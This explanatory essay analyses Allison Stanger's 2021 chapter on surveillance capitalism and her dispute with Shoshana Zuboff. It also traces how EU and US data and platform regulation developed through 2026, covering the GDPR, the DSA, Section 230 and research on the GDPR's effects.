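# Allison Stanger on surveillance capitalism and digital humanism in the United States and Europe

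## What is the chapter about, and what does a reader need to know first?

*The Real Cost of Surveillance Capitalism* (2022), subtitled *Digital Humanism in the United States and Europe*, is an essay by the American political scientist Allison Stanger about what large technology companies do with personal data and what democracies should do about it. It appears on pages 33 to 40 of *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022), in the part on participation and democracy. Hannes Werthner, Erich Prem, Edward Lee and Carlo Ghezzi edited the open-access book for Springer. Stanger consulted her web sources on April 13, 2021, and Springer put the chapter online that November, so the text dates from spring 2021, although the book is dated 2022. The editors wanted short pieces in a free format and collected 46, which went through a round of peer review. Readers had downloaded the book 824,000 times by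 March 2026, according to *History, impact, and future of the Digital Humanism movement* (2026), an event notice from TU Wien, Vienna's technical university.

Most of the essay is a reply to *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), an international best-seller by Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, about companies that make their money from personal data. Stanger shares Zuboff's alarm but blames the harms on weak governance rather than on capitalism. She sees the real harm as "knowledge inequality", a widening gap in knowledge, and so in power, between people and elites, between companies and the governments that try to regulate them, and between companies and their users. She concludes that the United States should learn from European regulation, and that democracies should accept that they cannot use AI as China does without giving up individual rights.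 Her argument is very compressed, and she presents no data of her own.

### Stanger and digital humanism

Stanger teaches at Middlebury College in Vermont. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's centre for the study of the internet, lists her earlier books in its profile *Allison Stanger*. They are *One Nation Under Contract* (2009), on the outsourcing of American power to private firms, and *Whistleblowers* (2019), a history that runs from George Washington to Donald Trump. She studied mathematics first, then took graduate degrees in Soviet studies and economics and a doctorate in political science. Her background in Soviet studies may help explain why the chapter relies so heavily on a comparison with a one-party state. Her next book, *Who Elected Big Tech?*, is due from Yale University Press around June 2027.

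Stanger's work on whistleblowers is also relevant to the chapter. She distinguishes whistleblowers, who expose misconduct, from leakers, who may reveal secrets that involve no misconduct. The Santa Fe Institute quotes her as wanting to judge whistleblowers by the content of their complaints, regardless of their motives. She treats surveillance in much the same way, judging it by who does it, to whom and under what rules. Early in the chapter, she writes that surveillance is neither good nor evil in itself, and that a state needs lawful surveillance for its security.

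The chapter rests on a distinction that Stanger drew in 2020 between what people want as consumers and what they owe each other as citizens. In a November 2019 talk that appears in Tracy and Stanger's *Consumers vs. Citizens*, she had already complained about prediction software that treats people as customers rather than citizens. Someone who hands over data for a free service may get a good deal as a consumer. But Facebook also sold advertisements to Russian troll farms before the 2016 election, which benefited the company at the expense of American public debate. The distinction also applies when someone moves a document from a laptop to a company's cloud storage. On the laptop, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects the document from unreasonable searches by the government. Stanger argued that in the cloud, the owner has swapped that protection for a corporate promise, and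 that the amendment does not cover what companies do with private information.

One of Stanger's examples is awkward. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock the phone of a man who had taken part in a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. Stanger saw this as a clash between a firm that had to please foreign customers and citizens who had an interest in preventing the next attack. But many of those citizens also wanted a phone that the government could not open, and Stanger herself counts privacy among their rights. Her general point still holds despite the example. If bargains that suit each consumer can add up to a loss for everyone as citizens, then better consumer choices will not repair the damage and somebody has to act for the public, which leads her to governance.

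Digital humanism, the other half of the chapter's title, is a movement that wants people to design and govern digital technology according to human values and needs. The name comes from a 2018 German book by Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld. The movement began at a workshop in Vienna on April 4 and 5, 2019, with over 100 participants from universities, government, industry and civil society, according to TU Wien's *Summary* of the event. Stanger is on TU Wien's list of *Speakers*. The participants discussed a draft manifesto at the end of the workshop and finished it online over the following weeks.

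The result, TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), has 32 authors, including Stanger. Most are at European institutions, and many are computer scientists. TU Wien's *Supporters* page shows 1,269 signatures, plus those of organizations such as Informatics Europe and the Austrian Computer Society. Six of the manifesto's eleven principles concern universities, researchers, practitioners and teaching. In the more pointed political principles, the signatories call for laws, made after broad public debate, that ensure fairness, accountability and transparency in algorithms. They want humans to keep making the decisions that affect human rights, with automated systems only in support. They call privacy and free speech essential to democracy. In the 2019 version, they also wrote that social media platforms "need to be altered" to protect both, but that sentence is missing from the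 version now on TU Wien's website.

They also want regulators to act against technology monopolies and restore competition. The aim is to keep markets and make them work, which is also the starting point of Stanger's chapter.

### How surveillance capitalism works

Zuboff uses "surveillance capitalism" to mean an economic order that takes private experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behaviour. She explains the whole mechanism in a few dense paragraphs in the opening of her book, which a magazine reprinted as *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). She tells it as history in her article *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), which is easier to follow.

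Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism begins with Google's search logs. Each search leaves a record of the user's behaviour. Google at first treated these records as waste, until its engineers learned to use them to improve the search engine. At that stage, users got back all the value of their data as better results, and Google had nothing left over to sell. In 2001, after the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google began using the logs to match advertisements to searches as well. Zuboff calls data beyond what a company needs to improve its service "behavioral surplus".

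Software turns the surplus into forecasts of what people will do now, soon or later. In a summary for Project Syndicate, Zuboff (2020) gives Google's clickthrough rate, a measure of how often people click on an advertisement, as the first such forecast to succeed worldwide. Google sold it to advertisers. Zuboff thinks users supply the raw material for the product, which is the forecast sold to businesses that want to bet on what users will do. She therefore rejects the popular saying that anyone who gets a service for free is the product. By her figures, Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

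Competition then pushed companies to make better forecasts. These need more data and more kinds of data, so companies moved beyond searches and clicks to the home, the car and the tone of a voice. According to Zuboff, they eventually saw that the surest way to predict behaviour is to cause it. Her example is the phone game Pokémon Go, in which players walk around a real town looking for cartoon creatures on their screens. The game needs their location to work, and the company can also use it to lead them to particular places. Restaurants, bars and shops pay the company to bring players to them, and a player who went out to catch a creature may also buy lunch there.

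It is harder to say how well the steering works in general. Much of Zuboff's evidence in the article is what people in the business told her or others. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, for instance, was pleased at the thought of changing what even five per cent of people do. Such statements are good evidence of what companies are trying to achieve but weaker evidence that they succeed, since people who build these tools have reasons to make them sound powerful.

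Zuboff uses the Nest thermostat to challenge the defense a company can make that its users agreed to all this. The thermostat, a Google device, learns a household's habits and uploads what it learns. Two University of London scholars calculated that a buyer who connected one to the devices and apps around it would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. A buyer who refuses Nest's terms loses the updates that keep the thermostat safe and reliable. Stanger also has to address consent, because part of her case against Zuboff is that people choose to hand over their data.

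### The laws in question

Stanger refers to two European laws and one American provision without stopping to explain them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. It requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, before using information about an identifiable person. People can ask a company to show them the data it holds on them and to correct it, and in some circumstances they can make the company erase it. Firms outside the EU must also comply if they offer goods or services to people inside it. For the most serious breaches, a regulator can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is more.

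The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what online platforms owe their users and the public. It covers, for example, how a platform handles reports of illegal content and explains its decision to someone whose post it removes. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the wider risks of their services, including risks to elections. The European Commission proposed the law in December 2020, but the Union did not adopt it until 2022. Stanger nevertheless writes that Europe "has already taken innovative steps" with the GDPR and the DSA, and recommends that Americans look at "the European data already in hand". In April 2021 Europe had almost three years of experience with the GDPR, but the DSA was still a draft, so nobody could have had data on its effects.

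The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that this American provision from 1996 gives online services two protections. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posts there. The service is also not liable for restricting, in good faith, access to material it considers objectionable. In the report's example, someone defamed by a Twitter user can sue the user, but a court would probably have to dismiss a suit against Twitter. Companies remain responsible for content they developed themselves. The provision is weaker now than when Stanger wrote about it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not protect a company from being sued. Masnick and Beadon's *section 230* coverage for the trade site Techdirt opposes the ruling, arguing that the provision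 was useful chiefly for ending baseless cases early.

### The beginning of 2021

Both protections mattered a great deal in the months before Stanger finished the chapter. On January 6, 2021, supporters of Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory. Facebook suspended Trump's account the next day, and Twitter banned him permanently on January 8, 12 days before Biden took office. Critics could blame Section 230 whether they thought the platforms had tolerated too much for too long or had just silenced a president. Trump and Biden had each called for its repeal in 2020.

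Stanger notes that social media helped the attackers to organise, and that video shot by citizens then helped to build the case against them. A few months earlier, the same platforms had helped the Black Lives Matter movement to change opinion around the world. She takes the ban on Trump as evidence that technology companies and governments are often opponents. She also saw an opportunity, because forty states were suing Facebook for buying up its rivals and the new administration looked ready to work with Europe on AI as a check on what she calls "digital authoritarianism".

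Zuboff took a much darker view of the same weeks. In an essay for the *New York Times* on January 29, 2021, she accused the technology companies of an "epistemic coup", her phrase for their unelected control over who knows what. She treated the attack on the Capitol as a warning of worse to come. Stanger considered the essay vital for understanding what Zuboff had come to believe since writing the book, and directs much of her criticism at it.

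## Is capitalism the wrong culprit, as Stanger argues against Zuboff?

Stanger's main criticism is that Zuboff blames capitalism for harms that good government could have prevented. This is only partly fair, because Zuboff also blames governments in the essay Stanger was criticising.

### The four stages of the coup

In *The Coup We Are Not Talking About*, Zuboff divides the epistemic coup into four stages, each of which prepares the next. It starts when companies take over what she calls epistemic rights by treating people's lives as free raw material and the resulting data as company property. This leads to epistemic inequality, the gap between what a person can know and what others can know about that person. The third stage is epistemic chaos, in which companies profit from spreading and targeting false information. Zuboff thought the world had reached this stage by January 2021. In the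 last stage, epistemic dominance, private computer systems take over the work of democratic government.

Most of her evidence is about the chaos. Facebook's internal research in 2016 and 2017 found that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64 per cent of joins to extremist groups. In 2020 the campaign group Avaaz counted about 300 million Facebook views for content from the ten most popular websites spreading Covid misinformation, compared with 70 million for content from ten leading health institutions. These figures support the claim that Facebook helped spread falsehoods, but they offer little evidence about the fourth stage, which is mostly a prediction in the essay.

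Stanger complains that Zuboff never defines epistemic rights, but Zuboff does so later in the same essay, where she describes a right to know about one's own experience and to decide who else may know about it. She thinks nobody wrote this right into law because nobody had threatened it on a large scale, just as no law protects the right to sit down.

Stanger also doubts that "epistemic" is the right word, because the companies hold data, which become knowledge only when somebody interprets them. The distinction is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with her own conclusion that the real harm is knowledge inequality.

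### Intent and soldiers

Stanger argues that a coup involves the military and an intention to seize power, and no army backed Facebook or Google. When Facebook cut off Trump, he could still send a mass email, and users who dislike a platform can move to another. In her view, the companies dominate information only as long as people let them.

The point about soldiers does not rebut Zuboff, who said from the beginning that there were none. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Zuboff, 2019) describes a power that works through networked devices "instead of armaments and armies". The definition at the front of the book already calls surveillance capitalism a "coup from above", meaning an overthrow of the people's sovereignty.

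Moving to another platform is also harder than Stanger suggests, as her own chapter helps to explain. She writes of the companies' "monopoly of information" and recommends watching the states' lawsuit against Facebook for buying Instagram and WhatsApp. If Facebook owns the platforms people would move to, those who switch are still using the same company's products.

Her point about intent is much better. Stanger thinks the companies chased shareholder value, neglected civic life and ended up with political power they did not want. Her evidence is that Mark Zuckerberg and other executives have repeatedly asked for appropriate regulation, though they may do so for many reasons.

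*Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (Zuboff, 2022) presents evidence that counts against Stanger's argument. Google founder Larry Page avoided anything that might "stir the privacy pot" and put the company's data gathering at risk. In a 2003 patent application, Google described ways to infer facts about users, including facts they had withheld for privacy. Uber founder Travis Kalanick told students that the company had succeeded through "regulatory disruption", and added that people in tech did not talk about that much.

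All this is good evidence that companies meant to take data and keep it free from legal control, but not that they set out to govern anyone. "Coup" therefore seems too strong, but Stanger's statement that the companies gained their power "inadvertently" is too weak. Zuboff herself calls the outcome an "accidental dystopia", but she means that citizens never chose it, and she does not excuse the companies.

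### Volunteered data

Stanger separates information that people volunteer from information that a company or government agency takes. The National Security Agency takes it from foreigners, whom the Fourth Amendment does not protect, while Facebook's users hand it over in return for using the platform. She acknowledges that a court might one day rule this consent involuntary, for instance because Facebook sold the data to others or because people needed a Facebook login to use other apps.

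The distinction is sound, but much of what companies collect is not volunteered, because people do not know they are giving it. Zuboff writes of a "fiction of choice", because what people knowingly share is a small part of what companies capture and infer. Zuboff (2020) gives examples in an earlier *New York Times* article, *You Are Now Remotely Controlled*. She explains that even the exclamation marks in a post or the colours in a photo can help to predict behaviour. The *Wall Street Journal* tested some popular apps and found that Facebook was receiving heart rates from one and menstrual cycle data from another, without the users' knowledge.

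Zuboff also argues in the article that privacy is a public matter, because one person's bargain can affect other people. When Delta Air Lines tested facial recognition at Atlanta airport, 98 per cent of about 25,000 weekly passengers opted in, and saved an average of two seconds each at boarding. She pairs this with a Microsoft database of 10 million images, which the company took from the internet without anyone's knowledge. Its users included two Chinese firms that supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the state keeps Uyghurs under constant surveillance. The link between the two cases is loose, since the Microsoft images did not come from airport gates. But Stanger had made the same general point in 2020, when she warned that a good deal for each consumer can be a bad one for citizens.

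### Partners or opponents?

Stanger reads Zuboff as saying that government and business are conspiring, and responds with cases in which the two fought, such as the ban on Trump and the European laws against tech companies' excesses.

Zuboff mainly describes an arrangement that grew up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Until then, Washington had been debating online privacy laws. Afterwards, the intelligence agencies wanted as much information as possible, and private companies could gather information that the law made hard for the agencies to gather themselves. Zuboff calls the resulting tolerance of the companies' data gathering "surveillance exceptionalism". In 2013, the CIA's chief technology officer spoke of a mission to collect everything and keep it forever, and credited Google, Facebook and others with making it possible.

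Fights in 2021 do not disprove earlier cooperation. Zuboff also does not think that companies have completely captured governments. In the coup essay she welcomes the American antitrust suits and the laws that the European Union and Britain were then proposing.

Zuboff also reads the ban on Trump differently. She points out that Facebook acted the day after it became clear that Democrats would control the Senate, and she interprets the ban as the company adjusting to the new people in power. But the ban also came the day after the attack on the Capitol, which is enough to explain the timing without either theory.

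### China

The comparison with China is the most important part of the chapter's argument. Stanger argues that capitalism cannot be the cause of surveillance, because the demand for data is just as strong in planned economies.

China shows that a state can build mass surveillance for its own purposes, so ending capitalism would not end surveillance. But profit may still drive data collection at Google, so China's example does not prove that capitalism is the wrong culprit. Zuboff treats the Chinese state's system as a deliberate project of authoritarian rule, distinct from surveillance capitalism, and she worries that state and commercial surveillance could merge.

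China is also an awkward example of an economy without capitalism. Stanger concedes that it has some capitalist features but considers the Communist Party's interventions, such as its restructuring of the businessman Jack Ma's companies, incompatible with capitalism. Yet Ma's companies and the search firm Baidu exist to make a profit. Some of the data that reaches the Chinese state may have begun as commercial data, much as it did in the United States after 2001.

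Stanger writes that the China Brain Project, which involves the military, harvests data from Baidu, and that this data feeds the country's Social Credit System, a scheme for rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad. She gives no source. The system runs mostly on official records, such as court judgments and regulators' findings against businesses, so it would take strong evidence to show that search data plays a large role. Her argument does not depend on the claim, because nobody in this dispute doubts that the Chinese state watches its citizens closely.

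### Absent governance

Stanger blames the absence of good governance rather than capitalism. Technology changed public life and democratic governments were slow to react, although she thinks they are able to.

Zuboff had been saying something very similar. She writes in the 2019 book that Google met few obstacles from law or competitors. In her article on collective action, she compares the new companies with those of the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth century, when the law did little to restrain American industrialists. She writes in the coup essay that democracies failed to make rules for the digital age, which left "a void where democracy should be". Her 2022 paper, which came too late for Stanger to use, opens with the words "Surveillance capitalism is what happened when US democracy stood down."

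Zuboff does not condemn capitalism as such either. Her 2019 definition calls surveillance capitalism a "rogue mutation of capitalism", which implies a healthier kind, and in *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism* she writes that surveillance has "hijacked" capitalism. In the last chapter of her 2019 book, she argues that older firms needed the public as workers and customers, which gave them some reason to treat people decently. Her symbol for this is the five dollars a day that Ford paid its workers. Surveillance capitalists, in her account, sell to other businesses and use the public's experience as raw material.

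Stanger still suspects that Zuboff's argument is Marxist. This is understandable, since Zuboff borrows Marx's image of capital as a vampire, and some readers on the left have welcomed the book as a kind of Marxist analysis. But the French review La Vie des idées (2019) roots the book in political liberalism and individual freedom, which fits the text better.

Stanger and Zuboff differ more over why governance was missing. Stanger says little about this except that governments were slow. Zuboff argues that the security agencies wanted the data and that the companies spent heavily on politics. By her account, nearly half the Senate received contributions from Facebook, Google and Amazon in 2018. If profits from surveillance help to keep the rules weak, then capitalism and weak governance are not rival explanations, because each sustains the other. Stanger's chapter does not answer this point,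 which is probably the largest gap in her argument.

Stanger and Zuboff also disagree about the remedy. Stanger thinks governments can regulate the trade in personal data. Zuboff wants to abolish the underlying business, because she thinks no regulation can make it safe for democracy. She is also less hopeful about antitrust than Stanger. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke Standard Oil into 34 companies, which together proved to be worth more than the original and went on selling oil. Zuboff argues that breaking up Facebook might likewise leave several companies in the same business.

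One set of figures in her 2022 paper could support either side. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated that the online advertising trade exposes an average American's activity and location 747 times a day, and an average European's 376 times. Stanger could cite the difference as evidence that governance works, since Europe has much stronger data protection law, but Zuboff could reply that 376 times a day is still a lot.

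### Two names for one inequality?

Stanger thinks that knowledge inequality destabilises liberal democracy. Zuboff was already using a similar term.

In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff defines epistemic inequality as unequal access to learning, imposed by hidden systems that capture and analyse information. Her main example is the gap between what people can know and what can be known about them. Stanger sees the same gap between companies and users, and she mentions the term in a footnote.

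Her version is broader, however, because it includes regulators who understand less than the firms they oversee and citizens whose education has not taught them to tell fact from fiction. She therefore recommends liberal education as well as new rules for data, whereas Zuboff mainly wants new legal rights. This breadth also makes knowledge inequality hard to define precisely. Stanger does not say how to measure it, or how much of the gap between the people and elites existed before the internet.

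### Did Zuboff change her mind?

Stanger suggests that Zuboff's thinking had moved on since the book. One of Stanger's two pieces of textual evidence is that the word "epistemic" appears 36 times in the coup essay and never in the book's 702 pages. The count may well be right, since the word is missing from the book's opening account of surveillance capitalism and from the start of its last chapter, where one would expect it. But the idea is in both passages, so Zuboff's vocabulary changed more than her argument did. She writes there of "unprecedented asymmetries in knowledge", and later of a "division of learning" that the companies control.

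The other piece of evidence relies on a wrong date. Stanger's footnote says that Zuboff published an article on epistemic inequality on January 24, 2021, five days before the coup essay, and that the two "suggest very different policy remedies". But the article, *You Are Now Remotely Controlled*, is dated 2020, and the web address in the footnote contains the same year, so it appeared a year and five days before the coup essay.

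Zuboff's remedies hardly changed between 2020 and 2021. In 2020 she wanted the law to establish epistemic rights that would stop companies taking people's experience as data, and to ban markets in predictions of human behaviour. She thought existing privacy and antitrust laws were necessary but insufficient. In 2021 she repeated all of this, including her comparison with the bans on selling human organs and babies. The earlier article has more about collective action by workers and citizens, and the later one adds that data should serve the public. Zuboff had not replaced a diagnosis of epistemic inequality with one of a coup, because the 2020 article already includes the phrase "bloodless coup from above", and in the 2021 article she treats epistemic inequality as the coup's second stage.

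### Critics on either side of Stanger

Other critics think Zuboff blames capitalism too little. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, has made this case at length, and the magazine *Current Affairs* has published a similar one. If ordinary competition for profit is enough to explain why companies gather data, then calling the result a rogue mutation of capitalism understates ordinary capitalism's responsibility. Morozov dislikes the phrase "surveillance capitalism" because he thinks it draws attention away from capitalism, while Stanger dislikes it because she thinks it draws attention away from government.

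*The New Atlantis*, a journal about technology and society, has published the opposite objection, that users gain from the exchange. This is close to Stanger's point about volunteered data. Zuboff denies that there is a real exchange and describes the free services as hooks. That is too sweeping, since people plainly get something from a search engine or a map. Her better argument is that use does not prove approval. She cites a Pew survey in which 81 per cent of Americans thought the risks of companies' data collection outweighed the benefits, and says that people keep using the services because they have no comparable alternative. The survey does not show that they would give up the services if they had the choice, but it does make it hard to treat all use as approval.

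### From accidental power to "digital sovereigns"

Stanger has since moved a long way towards Zuboff on corporate power. In 2021 she thought companies had gained this power by accident, and in 2022 she still wrote of a governance vacuum that the companies did not want. By March 2025, in the abstract for her Santa Fe Institute talk *Emperors, Gladiators, and Algorithms in Democracy's Public Square* (2025), she called platforms "quasi-governmental entities" as well as competitors in a market.

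Elon Musk seems to have had a lot to do with the change. In 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that President Trump set up to cut and reorganise the federal government. In her essay *Efficiency or Empire?*, Stanger doubts that Musk's motives were purely altruistic. She points to his companies, his ambitions in AI and his dislike of government oversight, and argues that access to sensitive government systems put him in a position to profit. She compares him with the British East India Company, which began in 1600 as a trading firm and gradually acquired the powers of a government.

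She extended the comparison to AI companies that September in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Berkman Klein Center (2025), summarizing the essay, quotes her warning of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns". She expects the companies to gain power by controlling information systems, using critical infrastructure as a weapon and moving money into cryptocurrency, beyond public control. In the essay, which the blog The Jackpot reposted as *The AI Raj*, she writes that AI firms "seek to leverage technical prowess to assume public functions". Here she claims intent, which she had denied in 2021.

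In December 2025 Stanger gave a lecture at Harvard with the same title as her forthcoming book, *Who Elected Big Tech?* In her abstract, published in the Weatherhead Center's *Science and Democracy Lecture* (2025), she describes "a constitutional crisis, not merely a regulatory vacuum". She writes that companies now hold something like governmental power over speech, commerce and civic life without the constitutional duties that bind governments. The title also recalls Zuboff's coup essay, which objects that "we never elected them to govern". Stanger quoted that line in 2021 when she rejected the idea of a coup. The book has been delayed, since the Santa Fe Institute was still announcing it for 2026 when she spoke there.

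Stanger's change of view does not mean she was wrong in 2021, because the world had changed too. Musk's role in government was new, and an elected president gave it to him. His conduct in 2025 is also weak evidence of what Google or Facebook wanted years before. Nor has Stanger turned against capitalism. The East India Company held a state charter, and in her account the trouble lasted until the Crown stepped in, so better governance is still the cure. The precedent is not very encouraging, though, because the Crown imposed colonial rule on Indians instead of giving them a government that answered to them.

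Stanger's most recent essay on the subject, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, September 2026), again applies the East India comparison to knowledge. She argues that AI companies are now colonising what humanity has learned. She borrows the phrase "dark commons" from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, who fears that answers will come without their sources and that the people behind those sources will never see who reads them. In 2021 Stanger worried chiefly about what companies know about their users. She now also worries that people will no longer know where their own knowledge comes from.

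## What did Stanger want the United States to learn from Europe, and what has happened since?

Despite the chapter's subtitle, Stanger spends only a few sentences comparing the United States with Europe. She calls Europe "a laboratory for promoting greater equality" and tells Americans to review its data when they think about Section 230, but she doesn't report any of that data. She also doesn't say which parts of the GDPR or the DSA she would copy.

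Stanger's remedies are scattered over the last two pages. She wants Americans to own their personal data and to have a right to be forgotten. She thinks governments can regulate the markets where third parties trade personal data. She recommends liberal education, hopes that better-educated citizens will "vote with their feet" and leave platforms they dislike, and tells readers to watch the antitrust suit against Facebook. She also mentions transparency in algorithmic judgments.

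The right to be forgotten comes from Europe. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to stop showing links to old notices about a Spanish man's debts in searches for his name, and the GDPR now contains a right to erasure. American courts would probably reject a similar rule for search engines, because the First Amendment strongly protects publishing true information. Stanger cites an article on the subject by the legal scholar Robert Post, but Post criticises the 2014 ruling. He argues that the court applied rules designed for bureaucratic files to public debate, where they do not fit.

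European law, however, does not establish data ownership. The GDPR gives people rights over their data without making it their property. Stanger takes the idea of ownership from the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier.

### What happens when someone reports an unlawful post

Suppose a Facebook user in Vienna falsely accuses a neighbour of a crime, and the neighbour reports the post. Under the DSA, Facebook is not liable for a post it does not know to be illegal. A clear enough report gives it that knowledge. If it then fails to act promptly, it loses its protection, and an Austrian court can apply ordinary defamation law to it. If Facebook removes the post, it has to give the author its reasons and a way to complain. It does not have to search everyone's posts for illegal ones, but as one of the largest platforms, it must examine whether its design helps illegal posts spread.

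If both people live in Ohio, the report has almost no legal effect. The leading case is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An anonymous America Online user advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received death threats. He complained to the company, but a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the company even after it knew about the posts.

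The judges worried that services would remove whatever anyone complained about if a complaint could make them liable. That is a serious objection to the European rule, since a platform may find it safer to delete a lawful post than to defend it. The DSA requires platforms to give reasons for removals and allow appeals, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

The American immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law and copyright. Congress has also moved towards the European approach for one kind of content. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request, to remove intimate images published without consent.

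Stanger's remark about European data makes more sense here than it first appears to, because Europe already had about twenty years' experience with an alternative to Section 230. The DSA was only a draft in 2021, but its rule on knowledge and liability came from an EU directive of 2000. Stanger could have used Europe's experience, but she does not mention the directive.

### The DSA in operation

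The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, and it has been slow. In December 2025 it imposed its first fine, €120 million, on X for blue check marks that misled users about who had been verified, a poor advertising archive, and restrictions on researchers. The Commission accepted X's proposed corrections on July 15, 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA* (2026), a French media-industry report.

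The neighbour's complaint in Vienna also depends on how easy it is to find the reporting form. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach it. The law already required the form to be easy to find, and Meta, which owns both platforms, has now promised to cut the number of clicks to two. The Commission opened its case in April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025. After 31 months, on November 30, 2026, it made Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 2026).

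The more ambitious cases are about how the platforms work and make money. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, the Commission says scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram produced billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. The Commission thinks Meta failed to assess the risk properly and did too little about it, even though the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. The Commission could fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

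A month earlier, the Commission had told TikTok to change its For You feed, as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported. The European Commission (2026) describes this too as a preliminary finding. So far the DSA has mainly changed procedures, and these cases do not yet show that it makes platforms less harmful, because both companies can still contest the findings.

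Stanger hoped that Europe and the United States would work together. Under President Trump, the American government has instead become one of the DSA's main opponents. In February 2025, Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations that burden American companies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine on X an attack on American platforms and the American people. On December 23, 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the country over what it called censorship of Americans. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner in charge of the DSA.

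The worry behind the opposition is reasonable, because the DSA's risk duties can affect lawful speech and a company may find it cheaper to apply one set of rules worldwide. But the Commission fined X over transparency and deceptive design, not for leaving up particular opinions.

### Personal data on each side of the Atlantic

Under the GDPR, health information has special protection, and a period-tracking app like the one that sent data to Facebook would normally need the user's explicit consent to share it. The user could also ask the company who had received the data.

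American health privacy law covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but not most apps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, still acted against Flo Health, the maker of a popular period-tracking app, and reached a settlement in 2021. The FTC's case relied heavily on Flo's promises to keep the data private, so a company that had promised less would have been harder to challenge.

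The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Twenty-four states have their own, so Americans' rights depend on where they live (Marwick, 2026, *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*). Some of the states' ideas do not come from Europe. California's Delete Act, for example, lets a resident send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. This is close to what Stanger meant by regulating third-party markets, and more convenient than writing to each company separately under the GDPR.

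### What the GDPR changed

Researchers have measured the GDPR's effects in several markets. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, used records from a company that tracked visitors to many online travel sites. They compared sites subject to the GDPR with similar sites that were not. The number of visitors the company could observe fell by about 12.5 per cent, but it could track the remaining visitors for longer.

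The authors think this is because some people had previously protected themselves by deleting their cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. Each of them looked to the company like a series of new visitors. When these people opted out under the GDPR, they gained real privacy and disappeared from the company's records. The remaining visitors became easier to follow, so the data on them became more useful.

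In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the outside firms that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15 per cent fewer of these firms, and the market had become 17 per cent more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained relative to smaller rivals. But both changes had largely faded by the end of 2018.

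The effects on new products look worse. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the apps left because of the GDPR, and that new arrivals fell by half. They mainly compared the store before and after the law, so other changes at Google could account for some of the drop. They also did not count users' privacy gains. Some of the lost apps may have been viable only because they could collect data freely, and users might not miss all of those.

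Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) have a better comparison group in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. Using records from a large cloud provider, they found that two years after the GDPR, European firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing than comparable American firms. They estimate that the law made data about 20 per cent more expensive for firms on average.

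These results support part of Stanger's case, because the GDPR did reduce data collection. They also complicate it, because large companies can meet a fixed set of legal duties more easily than small ones. A privacy law can therefore narrow the gap in knowledge between companies and users while increasing large companies' advantage over small ones. Stanger wanted both strong privacy law and more competition, but never considered that the first might hinder the second. Early versions of the travel and website studies were circulating by 2020, so she could have looked at them.

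### Europe reconsiders

The European Commission has since decided that its digital rules cost businesses too much. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws. The promised saving is €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

The most disputed change was to the definition of personal data. If a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and passes the file to a software firm, the hospital can still identify the patients, but the firm may not be able to. Under the Commission's proposal, the file could fall outside the GDPR while the firm holds it. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the member states rejected the change.

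The EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under that position, companies could use some sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards, and websites would not need consent for cookies that are necessary for a service, for measuring audiences or for security (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). None of this is law yet, and in late October the European Parliament had not settled its own position.

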